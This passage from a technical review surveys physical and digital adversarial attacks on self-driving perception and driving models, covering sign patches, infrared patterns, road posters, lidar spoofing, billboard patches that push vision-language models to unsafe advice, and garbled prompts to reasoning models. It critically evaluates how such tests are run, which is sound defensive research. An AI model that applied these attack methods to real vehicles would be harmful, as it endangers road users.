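In practice, a program draws a batch of random transformations at each step, applies them to the altered image and averages the gradients or scores. In this invented example, two patterns leave a two-class model with the following confidence in "stop sign":

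| | Head-on, bright | From the side, bright | Head-on, dusk | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Pattern B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.92 |

A search that used only the head-on view in bright light would choose pattern A, which fails in the other two views. Averaging the loss over all three views favours pattern B, which works in all of them, but an average can also favour a pattern that fails in most views. If pattern A reduced the confidence in the head-on view to 5%, its average loss would be 1.07 and the search would choose it, although it would still fail in the other two. Testers therefore need a separate result for each view even when the search used an average.

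The transformations also have to match conditions on the road. Zimmer and colleagues varied the viewing angle by up to 35 degrees, the lightness by 20% and the sign's rotation by 6 degrees, and added motion blur and small misalignments.

The best-known early demonstration used stickers on a stop sign. Evtimov and colleagues described an extension to object detectors at the end of 2017, before the main paper came out in 2018. They put stickers with a computed pattern on a real sign and filmed it. YOLO, a widely used detector, missed the sign in almost every frame and found it only from about a metre away. The same stickers worked less well on another detector, Faster R-CNN. The researchers had to simulate more conditions to fool a detector than to fool a classifier, probably because a detector also uses the sign's surroundings. The demonstration showed that physical attacks were possible,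 but the videos don't measure how often they succeed, and newer detectors have replaced those models.

### Recent tests on signs

Zimmer and colleagues presented their infrared attack at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The attack had five goals: making the system read a speed limit as the lowest limit, read it as the highest, read a stop sign as a speed limit, misread a sign in any way, or miss the sign entirely. They made ten patterns for each goal. The camera stood 4 metres before the sign and 2 metres to one side, or 7 metres before it when the goal was to hide the sign. For each goal, all ten patterns worked indoors and between eight and ten worked in a car park.

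Ten patterns are a small sample. If the true success rate were 75%, all ten would still work about 6% of the time. The success rate also ranged from 50 to 100% as the researchers moved the camera to positions 4 to 9 metres from the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 metres to the side. They then drove towards the sign from 30 metres away at 10 and 30 km/h, and the attack worked in 80 to 99% of the video frames.

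Bright light weakens the attack because it makes the infrared lamp's light stand out less. In simulation, the share of German stop signs that the classifier read as the chosen speed limit fell from 76% at 10 lux to 57% at 3,000 lux and 1% at 5,000 lux. The still tests took place at about 1,000 lux, while daylight often exceeds 10,000. The results seem most relevant to dusk, deep shade and car parks. The researchers tested only research models, not any carmaker's own software.

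In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for damage that looks natural. They trained an image generator, AdvWT, on 4,529 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs. A numerical code controls the dirt, cracks, rust and fading that it adds to a sign. The search tries 30 codes per step for up to 15 steps, keeping the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The attack needs only the classifier's confidence scores, which Irshad and colleagues call "gray-box" access and Zimmer and colleagues call black-box. Because the terms vary, readers need to check what an attacker could observe.

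Across eight classifiers, the average success rate was 91% on one set of signs and 93% on another. When the researchers tried the images on classifiers other than the one they had searched with, the average rates were 45 to 64% on the first set and 28 to 41% on the second. In a study with 32 participants, the images scored 3.7 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.2 for photographs of real signs.

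These figures are for the worst damage the search could find, whereas natural weathering isn't selected to fool a classifier. A classifier with no special training correctly classified 90.1% of photographs of signs with real damage. The physical evidence for AdvWT is also limited. The researchers printed a clean and an altered 50 km/h sign and photographed them with a phone from several distances and angles. They showed examples of the misreadings but didn't give a success rate.

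D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, ran a smaller but more systematic test. They used a QCar, a small research vehicle, with a YOLO detector running on board. The car stood still in front of a stop sign at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. The researchers tried three computed patches, each resembling an animal, and plain white and black squares. They used three sizes and three places on the sign, and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds each time. The table shows the average change in confidence for the largest patches:

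| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At the two shortest distances, the computed patches lowered the detector's confidence somewhat more than plain squares did, but most of the drop seems to come from covering part of the sign. A black square lowered confidence the most at 0.60 metres, and a white one at 0.90 metres. Even the largest drop left an average confidence of about 0.42, so a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still report the sign.

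### A printed road surface that registers as a car

Attacks can also cause false detections. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that lie flat on the road and make a camera-based 3D detector detect a vehicle that isn't there. Their method, AdvRoad, trains an image generator on more than 2,000 aerial photographs of road surfaces so that the posters resemble tarmac. It uses the detector's gradients to train the generator to produce posters that are detected as vehicles, then adjusts the poster to the scene. That last adjustment raised the success rate against one detector from 23% to 63%.

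For the digital test, the researchers inserted 2-by-4-metre posters into nuScenes recordings, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They made 2,000 placements for each detector. An attempt counted as a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. They tested three detectors, each with two image-processing networks (ResNet-50 and Swin), and included three controls:

| Detector | No poster | Random poster | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
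|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

The controls with no poster and with a random poster rule out most chance detections. Against BEVDet4D with ResNet-50, an ordinary vehicle photo worked almost as well as AdvRoad, whose main advantage there is that a person is less likely to notice it. The success rates also depend on how the researchers counted detections. They accepted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, and a car that ignored such uncertain objects would probably register fewer false ones. When they required the detected object to be within half a metre of the poster's centre, AdvRoad's success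 rate fell to between 8% and 29%.

The researchers then trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster. The poster made the detector report a ghost vehicle in 49% of 344 cases in sunlight, 28% of 276 in shade and 20% of 292 indoors. When the poster was wrinkled or partly covered, it worked in 40 to 44% of cases. The main physical results don't include a comparison with a random poster or a vehicle photo, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern.

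### False echoes in lidar

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that an attacker can create false points with another laser because a lidar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from an object 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. If a pulse from another laser reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point 15 metres away, where there is nothing.

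*SLAMSpoof* (2025) divides such attacks into injection, which adds false points, and removal, which erases real ones. Early injection attacks added a few hundred points, while later ones controlled about 7,000. Removal attacks can erase almost everything within an 80-degree arc. The most effective kind sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does, so false returns overwhelm the real echoes, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026).

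Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make false pulses easier to reject. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that mirrors can add objects to a lidar's data or remove them. The features would probably not help against this attack, because a mirror returns the lidar's own pulse, with the right fingerprint, from a misleading direction.

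*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) tested attacks on localisation, the component that estimates the car's position by matching lidar points against earlier scans or a map. Two attacks injected false points across the same 80-degree arc. One formed a wall that stayed 50 metres from the lidar, and the other moved the points between 1 and 50 metres away in a repeating five-second cycle. An attempt succeeded if it made the position estimate sufficiently wrong. The average success rate over three localisation algorithms was 23% for the fixed wall and 87% for the moving points. Testing only the fixed wall would have understated how vulnerable the algorithms were.

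### How an attack test can mislead

A weak attack can make a defence look strong. Suppose an engineer multiplies the toy classifier's score by 1,000. The classifier makes the same decisions, but its confidence in the stop sign is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The gradient attack then leaves the image unchanged and its success rate falls to 0%, yet the altered image from the earlier example still fools the classifier. Evtimov and colleagues noted in 2017 that Carlini and Wagner had shown that existing defences were inadequate against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

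In the recent AdvRoad study, Wang and colleagues retrained detectors on posters and then attacked them again. Retraining reduced the success rate of an older method, which uses a single fixed poster, from up to 91% to less than 2%. The AdvRoad method, which can produce many different posters, still succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Testing only the older method would have made the problem seem almost solved.

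Testers can guard against this by combining gradient, query and substitute attacks, and by designing at least one attack specifically to defeat the defence. They can also remove the limit on how much the attack may change the image. The success rate should then approach 100%, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty, because without a limit it could replace the stop sign with a different picture.

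Test conditions can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Zimmer and colleagues proposed rejecting any sign image that contains too many separate shapes. This reduced the attack's success to 2% in still photographs but only to 25% in video from a moving car. They used a different threshold for each, apparently chosen on the same images they then scored, whereas a car would need a threshold that works on new images. They also made their attack patterns without accounting for the defence, and an attacker who knew about it could look for patterns with fewer shapes.

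Testing at a single viewing distance can make an attack look much stronger or weaker than it is. On the QCar, the largest computed patches lowered confidence by more than 40% at 0.30 metres but had almost no effect at 0.90 metres. AdvRoad worked best at 9 to 10 metres in a test on a second dataset, because a nearer poster may not fit in the camera's view and a more distant one covers few pixels. Testers should include the distance at which the car has to react. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop, but the stationary infrared tests went no further than 9 metres. The drive-past tests started at 30 metres, but their result is a share of all frames, so it doesn't show at which distances the attack worked.

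Finally, a test needs a control, such as a plain sticker of the same size and in the same place as the computed one. Zimmer and colleagues checked that their signs remained readable under infrared light with no pattern, which rules out the lamp as the sole cause. A random pattern would have been a stricter control, because random squares fooled the classifier almost half the time in their simulation. If a plain sticker causes as many errors as a computed one, the system has a weakness to partly covered signs. An attacker could exploit that weakness without any skill, and a patch of snow could cause the same failure.

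## Measuring whether a fooled component makes the vehicle fail

When a sticker hides a stop sign from the detector, a memory of earlier frames, a stored map, a planner or a driver may correct the error. Some of these can also make an error last longer. Testers therefore have to repeat the attack on a complete system and record what it does.

### Published attacks on cars in the showroom

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four commercially available car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tested previously published attacks on them. They presented the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. To protect the makers, they call the four models C1 to C4 and list five candidates, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, without saying which four they tested.

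The researchers drove each car past stop signs and 25 mph signs that carried patterns meant to hide them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, using three published methods called RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the methods had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three and checked that their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better.

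C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. That makes five recognition functions, and with three methods and two detectors there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove each combination three times. The table shows how many combinations hid the sign:

| Method | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
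|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two patterns that worked hid the stop sign from C2 in all three drives. Results on research models were a poor guide to which patterns would work. RP2 hid the sign from C2 despite having the worst record in the original papers. FTE had the best record there, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but had no effect in any combination.

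Three drives are too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time. A pattern that succeeds half the time would fail in all three drives one time in eight. The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is generous, because they count the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and assume that one model represents everything its brand sells. Leaving out the untested brand would lower the figure to between 19 and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

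The test also did not measure braking. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and just after it passes a speed-limit sign. The results therefore show whether the whole recognition system failed, but not whether a car would have driven through a junction without stopping.

### A sign that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept showing a stop sign until the car had passed it. To measure how long each car retained a sign, they parked it in front of one, showed the sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time, but C1 had lost it after 20 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for 3 seconds at most. The researchers call the longer retention spatial memorisation, because the system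 stores the sign's type and position and clears them only when the car passes that position.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has *n* separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *p*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment:

P(hide) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

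To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. It fails at all *n* moments with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success at each moment | Hide, *n* = 5 | Fake, *n* = 5 | Hide, *n* = 10 | Fake, *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | almost 100% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 95% | almost 100% | 90% | almost 100% |

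If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments in an approach, it hides a real sign in about 35% of approaches but fakes a sign in almost all of them.

The number of moments depends on the car's speed. If the sign is visible over a distance *d*, and a car driving at speed *v* needs a time *t* to store a detection, then *n* = *d*/(*vt*). With *d* = 30 metres and *t* = 1 second, a car at 30 mph has about two moments and a car at 5 mph has about 13. An attack with *p* = 0.9 would hide the sign in 79% of approaches at 30 mph and 24% at 5 mph. The commercial test took place on the roof of a car park with a 5 mph limit, so its 6.67% may understate how often the same patterns would work on a road.

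Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to reassess the three methods. They filmed printed patterns outdoors, measured how often each one fooled a detector at each distance, and calculated the effect on a car with a memory at 25 to 35 mph. Against the detector it was computed for, RP2 hid a stop sign in all frames from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 57%, but its calculated success with memory was 6.6%. FTE fell from 48% to 5% and SIB from 87% to 45%. A version of SIB that fakes signs fooled the detector in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its calculated success with memory was 88%.

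### Why the moments are not independent

A sign and its lighting change little between consecutive frames, so an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. In an extreme case, a pattern might work at every moment on cloudy days and never in sunshine. If 90% of days were cloudy, *p* would still be 0.9, but the pattern would hide the sign in 90% of approaches instead of 35%, and fake a sign in 90% of approaches instead of nearly all of them.

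Variation with distance has the opposite effect on hiding a sign. A pattern that always works at nine of the ten moments and never at the tenth also averages 90%, but it never hides the sign from a car with a memory. Testers can avoid assuming independence by filming complete approaches and counting those in which the detector missed the sign throughout.

They should also count only the moments that come early enough for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 31 metres to stop under the assumptions used earlier for the infrared tests. If a sticker hides the sign until the car is 10 metres away, the dashboard will still show the sign before the car passes it, so the commercial test would count the attack as failed even though the car would run past the stop line.

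A carmaker could make signs harder to fake by having the car store a sign only after several detections, but this would make real signs easier to hide. Suppose the car checks for a sign at ten independent moments during each approach and requires three detections instead of one. A fake that works at 10% of moments would then succeed in 7% of approaches, down from 65%. An attack that hides a real sign at 90% of moments would succeed in 93% of approaches, up from 35%.

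Memory also complicates attacks that change a sign's label. If the car keeps the first label it stores, the attack has to work at long range, but if a later label replaces an earlier one, a speed-limit attack has to work close to the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

Memory does not easily explain the low success rate across the four cars in the commercial test. C1 showed no long memory and resisted all six attacks, while C2 has a long memory and was the only car that any attack defeated. Most patterns may have failed to transfer because the commercial detectors differ too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

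### Roadside patches and models that give driving advice

When a model turns images directly into driving decisions, testers have to measure the decision itself. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) measures the decisions of three vision-language driving systems in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Dolphins describes the scene in free text, OmniDrive adds three-dimensional coordinates, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before deciding.

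In the first scenario, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses. A one-square-metre patch fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter and is meant to make the model recommend accelerating on the grounds that the road is clear. In the second, the car is on a motorway at 85 km/h, and a 2 by 1 metre billboard is meant to make the model recommend a right turn towards a concrete barrier. The attacker has black-box access and uses about 6,000 queries per patch.

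The researchers sampled a frame every half second and counted those in which the model gave the unsafe advice:

| Model | Unsafe advice without a patch | Crosswalk, with patch | Motorway, with patch | Mentions the pedestrian, without / with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92% / 21% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 90% / 35% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 95% / 48% |

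The success rates were 73.5 to 76.0% across both scenarios. The patches worked best from 10 to 25 metres away, where they would do the most harm. A car at 30 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop, under the same braking assumptions as before.

LeapVAD's figures also show that the model may recommend accelerating even when it detects a pedestrian. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of the frames and recommended accelerating in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a sentence about an empty crossing would also count.

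The unsafe advice persisted, with the longest unbroken run averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or more than 3 seconds. If the frames had been independent, with a success rate of 75%, the longest run in ten frames would average only about five. A filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would therefore be a weak defence.

Fernandez and colleagues call their tests closed-loop, but the results cover only what the models recommended. They don't report collisions, and their measure doesn't depend on whether the car acts on the advice. A separate planner might have refused to accelerate towards a pedestrian. The comparison without a patch also doesn't show how much of the effect an ordinary bright advertisement would have caused. The results are evidence that patches can corrupt the advice, but the crash rate is unknown.

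### Moving a patch from one architecture to another

An attacker who prints a billboard won't know which model each passing car uses. In an earlier study with the same simulator, scenarios and three systems, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch for each model and tried it on the other two. They ran five trials for each pairing. These are the shares of unsafe advice at the crosswalk:

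| Patch computed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the motorway, transferred patches succeeded in 62 to 74% of frames. A single patch computed against all three models at once succeeded in 64 to 70%. Combining the predictions of several models reduced the success rate only slightly, to 58–64%.

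The paper's headline figures of 73 to 91% are transfer rates, meaning a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was computed for. A patch that was weak on its original model can therefore still have a high transfer rate. The paper also appears to miscalculate some of these rates. LeapVAD's patch succeeded slightly more often on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%), so the rate should be 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. The motorway results have the same problem.

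Fernandez and colleagues conclude that Dolphins is the most vulnerable to transferred patches and that OmniDrive's different image encoder partly protects it. With the corrected rate, OmniDrive is the most vulnerable. The plain success rates of transferred patches hardly differ between models, averaging 63 to 65% of frames on each. The evidence doesn't support choosing one of these architectures over another for its resistance to transferred patches.

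It is harder to explain why patches transferred so well here and so badly to commercial cars. The three systems are all public research models that received the same simulated camera image. A patch on a real street has to work after printing, in daylight, and with an unfamiliar camera and model. A high transfer rate between research models is a reason to test a production car, but it can't replace that test.

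### Garbled text and a car that drives differently

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, corrupted the text instructions given to NVIDIA's reasoning models and left the camera images unchanged. They changed capitalisation, scrambled words and replaced characters, but kept the meaning recognisable. The attack needs only black-box access. They tested it on Alpamayo 1 and on Alpamayo 1.5, which had additional reinforcement learning.

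In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a scene as a success if any version worked. For Alpamayo 1, they could change some part of the written reasoning in up to 89% of scenes and add at least 1 metre to the path error in 34%. The figures for Alpamayo 1.5 were 63% and 12%. Allowing 100 attempts helps the attacker because only one has to work. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.4% would produce the 34% figure.

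In the closed-loop test, the attacker could not choose which text corruption to use. Across 50 simulated clips, the model received one at random each time it planned, and the car followed the resulting path. An attack succeeded if the car stayed more than a set margin further from the recorded route than it had with clean text, for several consecutive steps. Attacks succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5.

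Most of these deviations did not cause a crash. Corrupted text led to only about three or four more collisions for Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made it do so less often. Chance may also account for part of the path success rate, because Alpamayo starts each path from random noise, so two drives with identical clean text can differ. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtracted the deviation of a clean drive, but a second clean drive would have shown how often chance alone meets their criterion.

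A clearly written malicious instruction did less harm than a garbled harmless one. With clean text, the models mostly ignored the malicious content, and the path error was slightly lower than with neutral instructions. Changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the path, so a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of trouble could miss a dangerous path.

The attack requires a way to corrupt the text. Speech recognition could garble a passenger's request, but a carmaker can store the standard prompt in the software, where a passenger can't alter it. A simple program that corrects words against a short vocabulary reduced the attack's success rate against Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 84% to 43% in the open-loop test, although the attacker did not try to evade it.

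### A stalled car and a car off the road

An attack can stop a car from finishing its route in very different ways. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo, an end-to-end model, on ten closed-loop routes in CARLA. They altered one camera frame in ten and compared their method, AFM, with five others:

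| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Fast gradient method | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| Projected gradient descent | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| AFM | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

NCF, which changes the image's colours, reduced route completion the most, but the car hit nothing because it never moved. The fast gradient method had the least effect on route completion but caused the most collisions. AFM sent the car off the road most often, and its changes to the image were the hardest to see. Ranking these attacks by route completion alone would give nearly the reverse of their order by crashes. With only ten routes, however, one stuck car changes the last column by 10 points.

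AFM requires a powerful attacker, who can digitally alter the images the model receives and has access to the gradients of its image-processing network. Zeng and colleagues call this "gray-box" access because the attacker doesn't need the rest of the model. Each altered image took almost 7 seconds to compute, so the attack could not keep up with a moving car. The team suggests printing the patterns on roadside objects, but tested only digital images.

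The attack also transferred less well than the patches on the vision-language systems. Images computed for SimLingo fooled TransFuser, a model with a different design, in 13% of cases. Images computed for TransFuser fooled SimLingo in 47% of cases, but all six methods scored between 45 and 51%. NCF did better against SimLingo with images computed for TransFuser (45%) than when it targeted SimLingo directly in daylight (32%). The similar scores suggest that SimLingo may have planned badly on many of these images for some reason other than the attack. Testing it on the unaltered images would show whether it did.

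### Connecting the simulator to a physical car

A simulator can repeat a dangerous approach thousands of times, but its model of the brakes, steering and computer delays may be wrong. MetAdv, a testing platform presented in 2025, links the simulation to a physical vehicle. From top to bottom, its three layers generate attacks, run them in simulated traffic and execute the driving on the vehicle. The vehicle's response goes back into the simulation, and the platform uses the results to develop further tests. MetAdv works with modular systems, end-to-end models and vision-language models. It can also record a driver's behaviour and physiological signals, which is useful for testing driver assistance.

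In such a hybrid test, a real car might drive on an empty track while the simulator places it in a virtual street with a crossing pedestrian and an altered bus shelter. The simulator sends the virtual camera image to the driving model, and the model's commands move the real car. Sensors measure the car's position and speed, which the simulator uses to draw the next image. If the car brakes too late, it hits only the virtual pedestrian.

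The delay is worth measuring because an extra 0.3 seconds between the image and the brakes adds 4.2 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. However, a virtual image bypasses the camera lens and the printed patch, so a hybrid test can show that the car would react badly to a successful attack, but not that the attack would work on a real street.

### Choosing the test

The four kinds of test cost very different amounts, so it makes sense to use the cheaper ones to decide what deserves an expensive one:

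| Test | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Finding which patterns fool perception, and at what distances | Memory, maps, planning and braking |
| Simulation | Finding which perception failures lead to bad driving | Real optics, printing and vehicle response |
| Hybrid | Measuring delays and braking without endangering anyone | Usually the real camera's view of the attack |
| Track | Checking the complete attack on the complete car | Rare conditions and large numbers of runs |

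Before running any of these tests, the tester defines failure by what the vehicle does, such as crossing the stop line at more than 5 km/h. Stops made for no reason should be counted separately. The tester also needs a threat model and a plain-sticker control, as in the perception tests.

For a modular system, the tester then films complete approaches and records the detector's output in each frame. The tester moves a pattern that hides a sign on to simulation if it can keep the sign undetected until the car is too close to stop. A pattern that fakes a sign moves on if it works for as long as the system needs to store a sign, which may be a single moment. An end-to-end model may have no detector to examine, so its tests start in simulation, with the pattern drawn into the camera images.

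In the simulator, the tester can replay the recorded detector errors to the planner at different speeds and in different traffic. A run in which the detector never reports the sign is also useful. If the car still stops because the sign is on its stored map, the sticker is a lower priority on mapped roads, and the tester should repeat the run with the sign missing from the map. The tester also needs to repeat clean drives, because their variation shows how large an effect must be to distinguish it from chance.

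A hybrid test is worth the effort when the simulated car stops only just in time, or hits something at low speed, because a small error in the simulated brakes could reverse the result. If the car fails by a wide margin, more precise braking data won't change the conclusion.

A track test is necessary when the result depends on how a real camera records a printed pattern, laser or infrared lamp. It may also be the only option for an outside tester, since Wang and colleagues could not run the commercial cars' software in a simulator. The car should drive at normal road speed where this is safe, with foam or inflatable targets in place of people and vehicles. The tester should include the patterns that were most dangerous in simulation and several that were harmless there. Otherwise, the test can reveal the simulator's false alarms but not the attacks it missed.

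## Searching in simulation for traffic situations that cause failure

A driving model can also crash in clear weather, with unaltered signs, because of what another driver does. Dangerous situations are rare in recordings and risky to stage, so engineers look for them in simulation. A search program controls the other road users while the tested model drives, and keeps the behaviour that leads to a crash.

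Many crashes that such a program finds are useless. If a simulated lorry swerves through the central barrier into the car, no driving model could have prevented the crash, and few lorry drivers would ever do it. Engineers want behaviour *x* that makes the tested model *M* crash but that a competent reference driver *D* could survive. Among such cases, they want the most likely:

maximise *p*(*x*), subject to crash(*M*, *x*) = 1 and crash(*D*, *x*) = 0

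Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the behaviour in ordinary traffic. Testers have to choose the models used for both *p* and *D*, and these choices largely determine what the search finds.

### A car cuts in

Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway when another car moves into its lane and continues at a steady 20 m/s. The car closes in at Δ*v* = 10 m/s until the driver or software reacts, after a time *ρ*, and then brakes at a rate *a*. It avoids a crash if the initial gap *g* is large enough:

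*g* > Δ*v* · *ρ* + Δ*v*²/(2*a*)

With *a* = 6 m/s², a competent driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs 15.8 metres. If the tested model takes 1.2 seconds, it needs 20.3 metres. The table shows the speed at which the cars collide:

| Gap | Instant reaction | Competent driver (0.75 s) | Tested model (1.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 7 km/h | 35 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 12 m | No crash | 24 km/h | 36 km/h |
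| 18 m | No crash | No crash | 19 km/h |
| 25 m | No crash | No crash | No crash |

The competent driver would have avoided a crash only in the 18-metre cut-in. At 8 metres, braking alone can't prevent a crash. Whether the 12-metre crash counts as avoidable depends on the standard, since a system that reacted in a third of a second would avoid it. That crash is also worth recording because the tested model hits the other car 12 km/h faster than the competent driver does.

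Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on the conditions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the competent driver needs 20 metres, so the 18-metre crash becomes unavoidable. An empty lane alongside could make it avoidable again. The other driver's next action matters even more. If the car that cut in then brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², the competent driver needs 64 metres. A search program can therefore make a crash unavoidable after almost any cut-in by adding an emergency stop.

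*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the fixed reaction time with a simulation of a skilled, attentive human driver. It calls a collision preventable if that driver would crash less than half the time. At 10 m/s, all cut-ins with gaps above 20 metres were preventable by this rule.

### Random sampling and optimisation

The simplest search draws speeds and gaps at random from distributions that match real traffic. Its results also help estimate how often failures would occur on the road, but most runs produce no failure. In the 2023 study, the simulated human crashed in 24 of 10,000 cut-ins and in none of 10,000 approaches to a slower vehicle. The study estimated the probability of a crash in the second situation as 2.56 in a million, so a tester would need about 390,000 random runs to see one on average.

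Optimisation uses each result to choose the next scenario. PAFOT, for example, divides the area around the car into nine cells and gives each of the other vehicles a sequence of cells and speeds. A genetic algorithm keeps the sequences that came closest to a crash, combines and alters them, and runs the new versions. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used the same cells but had a small language model write the scenarios, with a more capable one giving advice whenever the search stalled. They compared both methods with ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios without learning from the results. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the tested car at a target speed of 60 or 48 mph:

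| Method | Scenarios with a crash, 60 / 48 mph | Crashes labelled avoidable, 60 / 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 52% / 76% | 24% / 79% |
| PAFOT | 78% / 81% | 31% / 31% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 91% / 90% | 40% / 80% |

At 60 mph, most of the crashes that each method found were labelled unavoidable. The labels are rough, and Ghazal and colleagues describe their thresholds as heuristic. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to brake to a standstill at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 metres to spare. A car at 30 m/s would need 71 metres of clear road, so this rule would label the 18-metre cut-in unavoidable unless there was space alongside. The rule does not account for the other car moving away. It also leaves out reaction time, which makes other crashes look easier to avoid than they are.

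It is also unclear how much the second language model helped. At 60 mph, the scenarios written with its advice produced 77% of the crashes, but they also made up 78% of the scenarios.

### Adaptive stress testing

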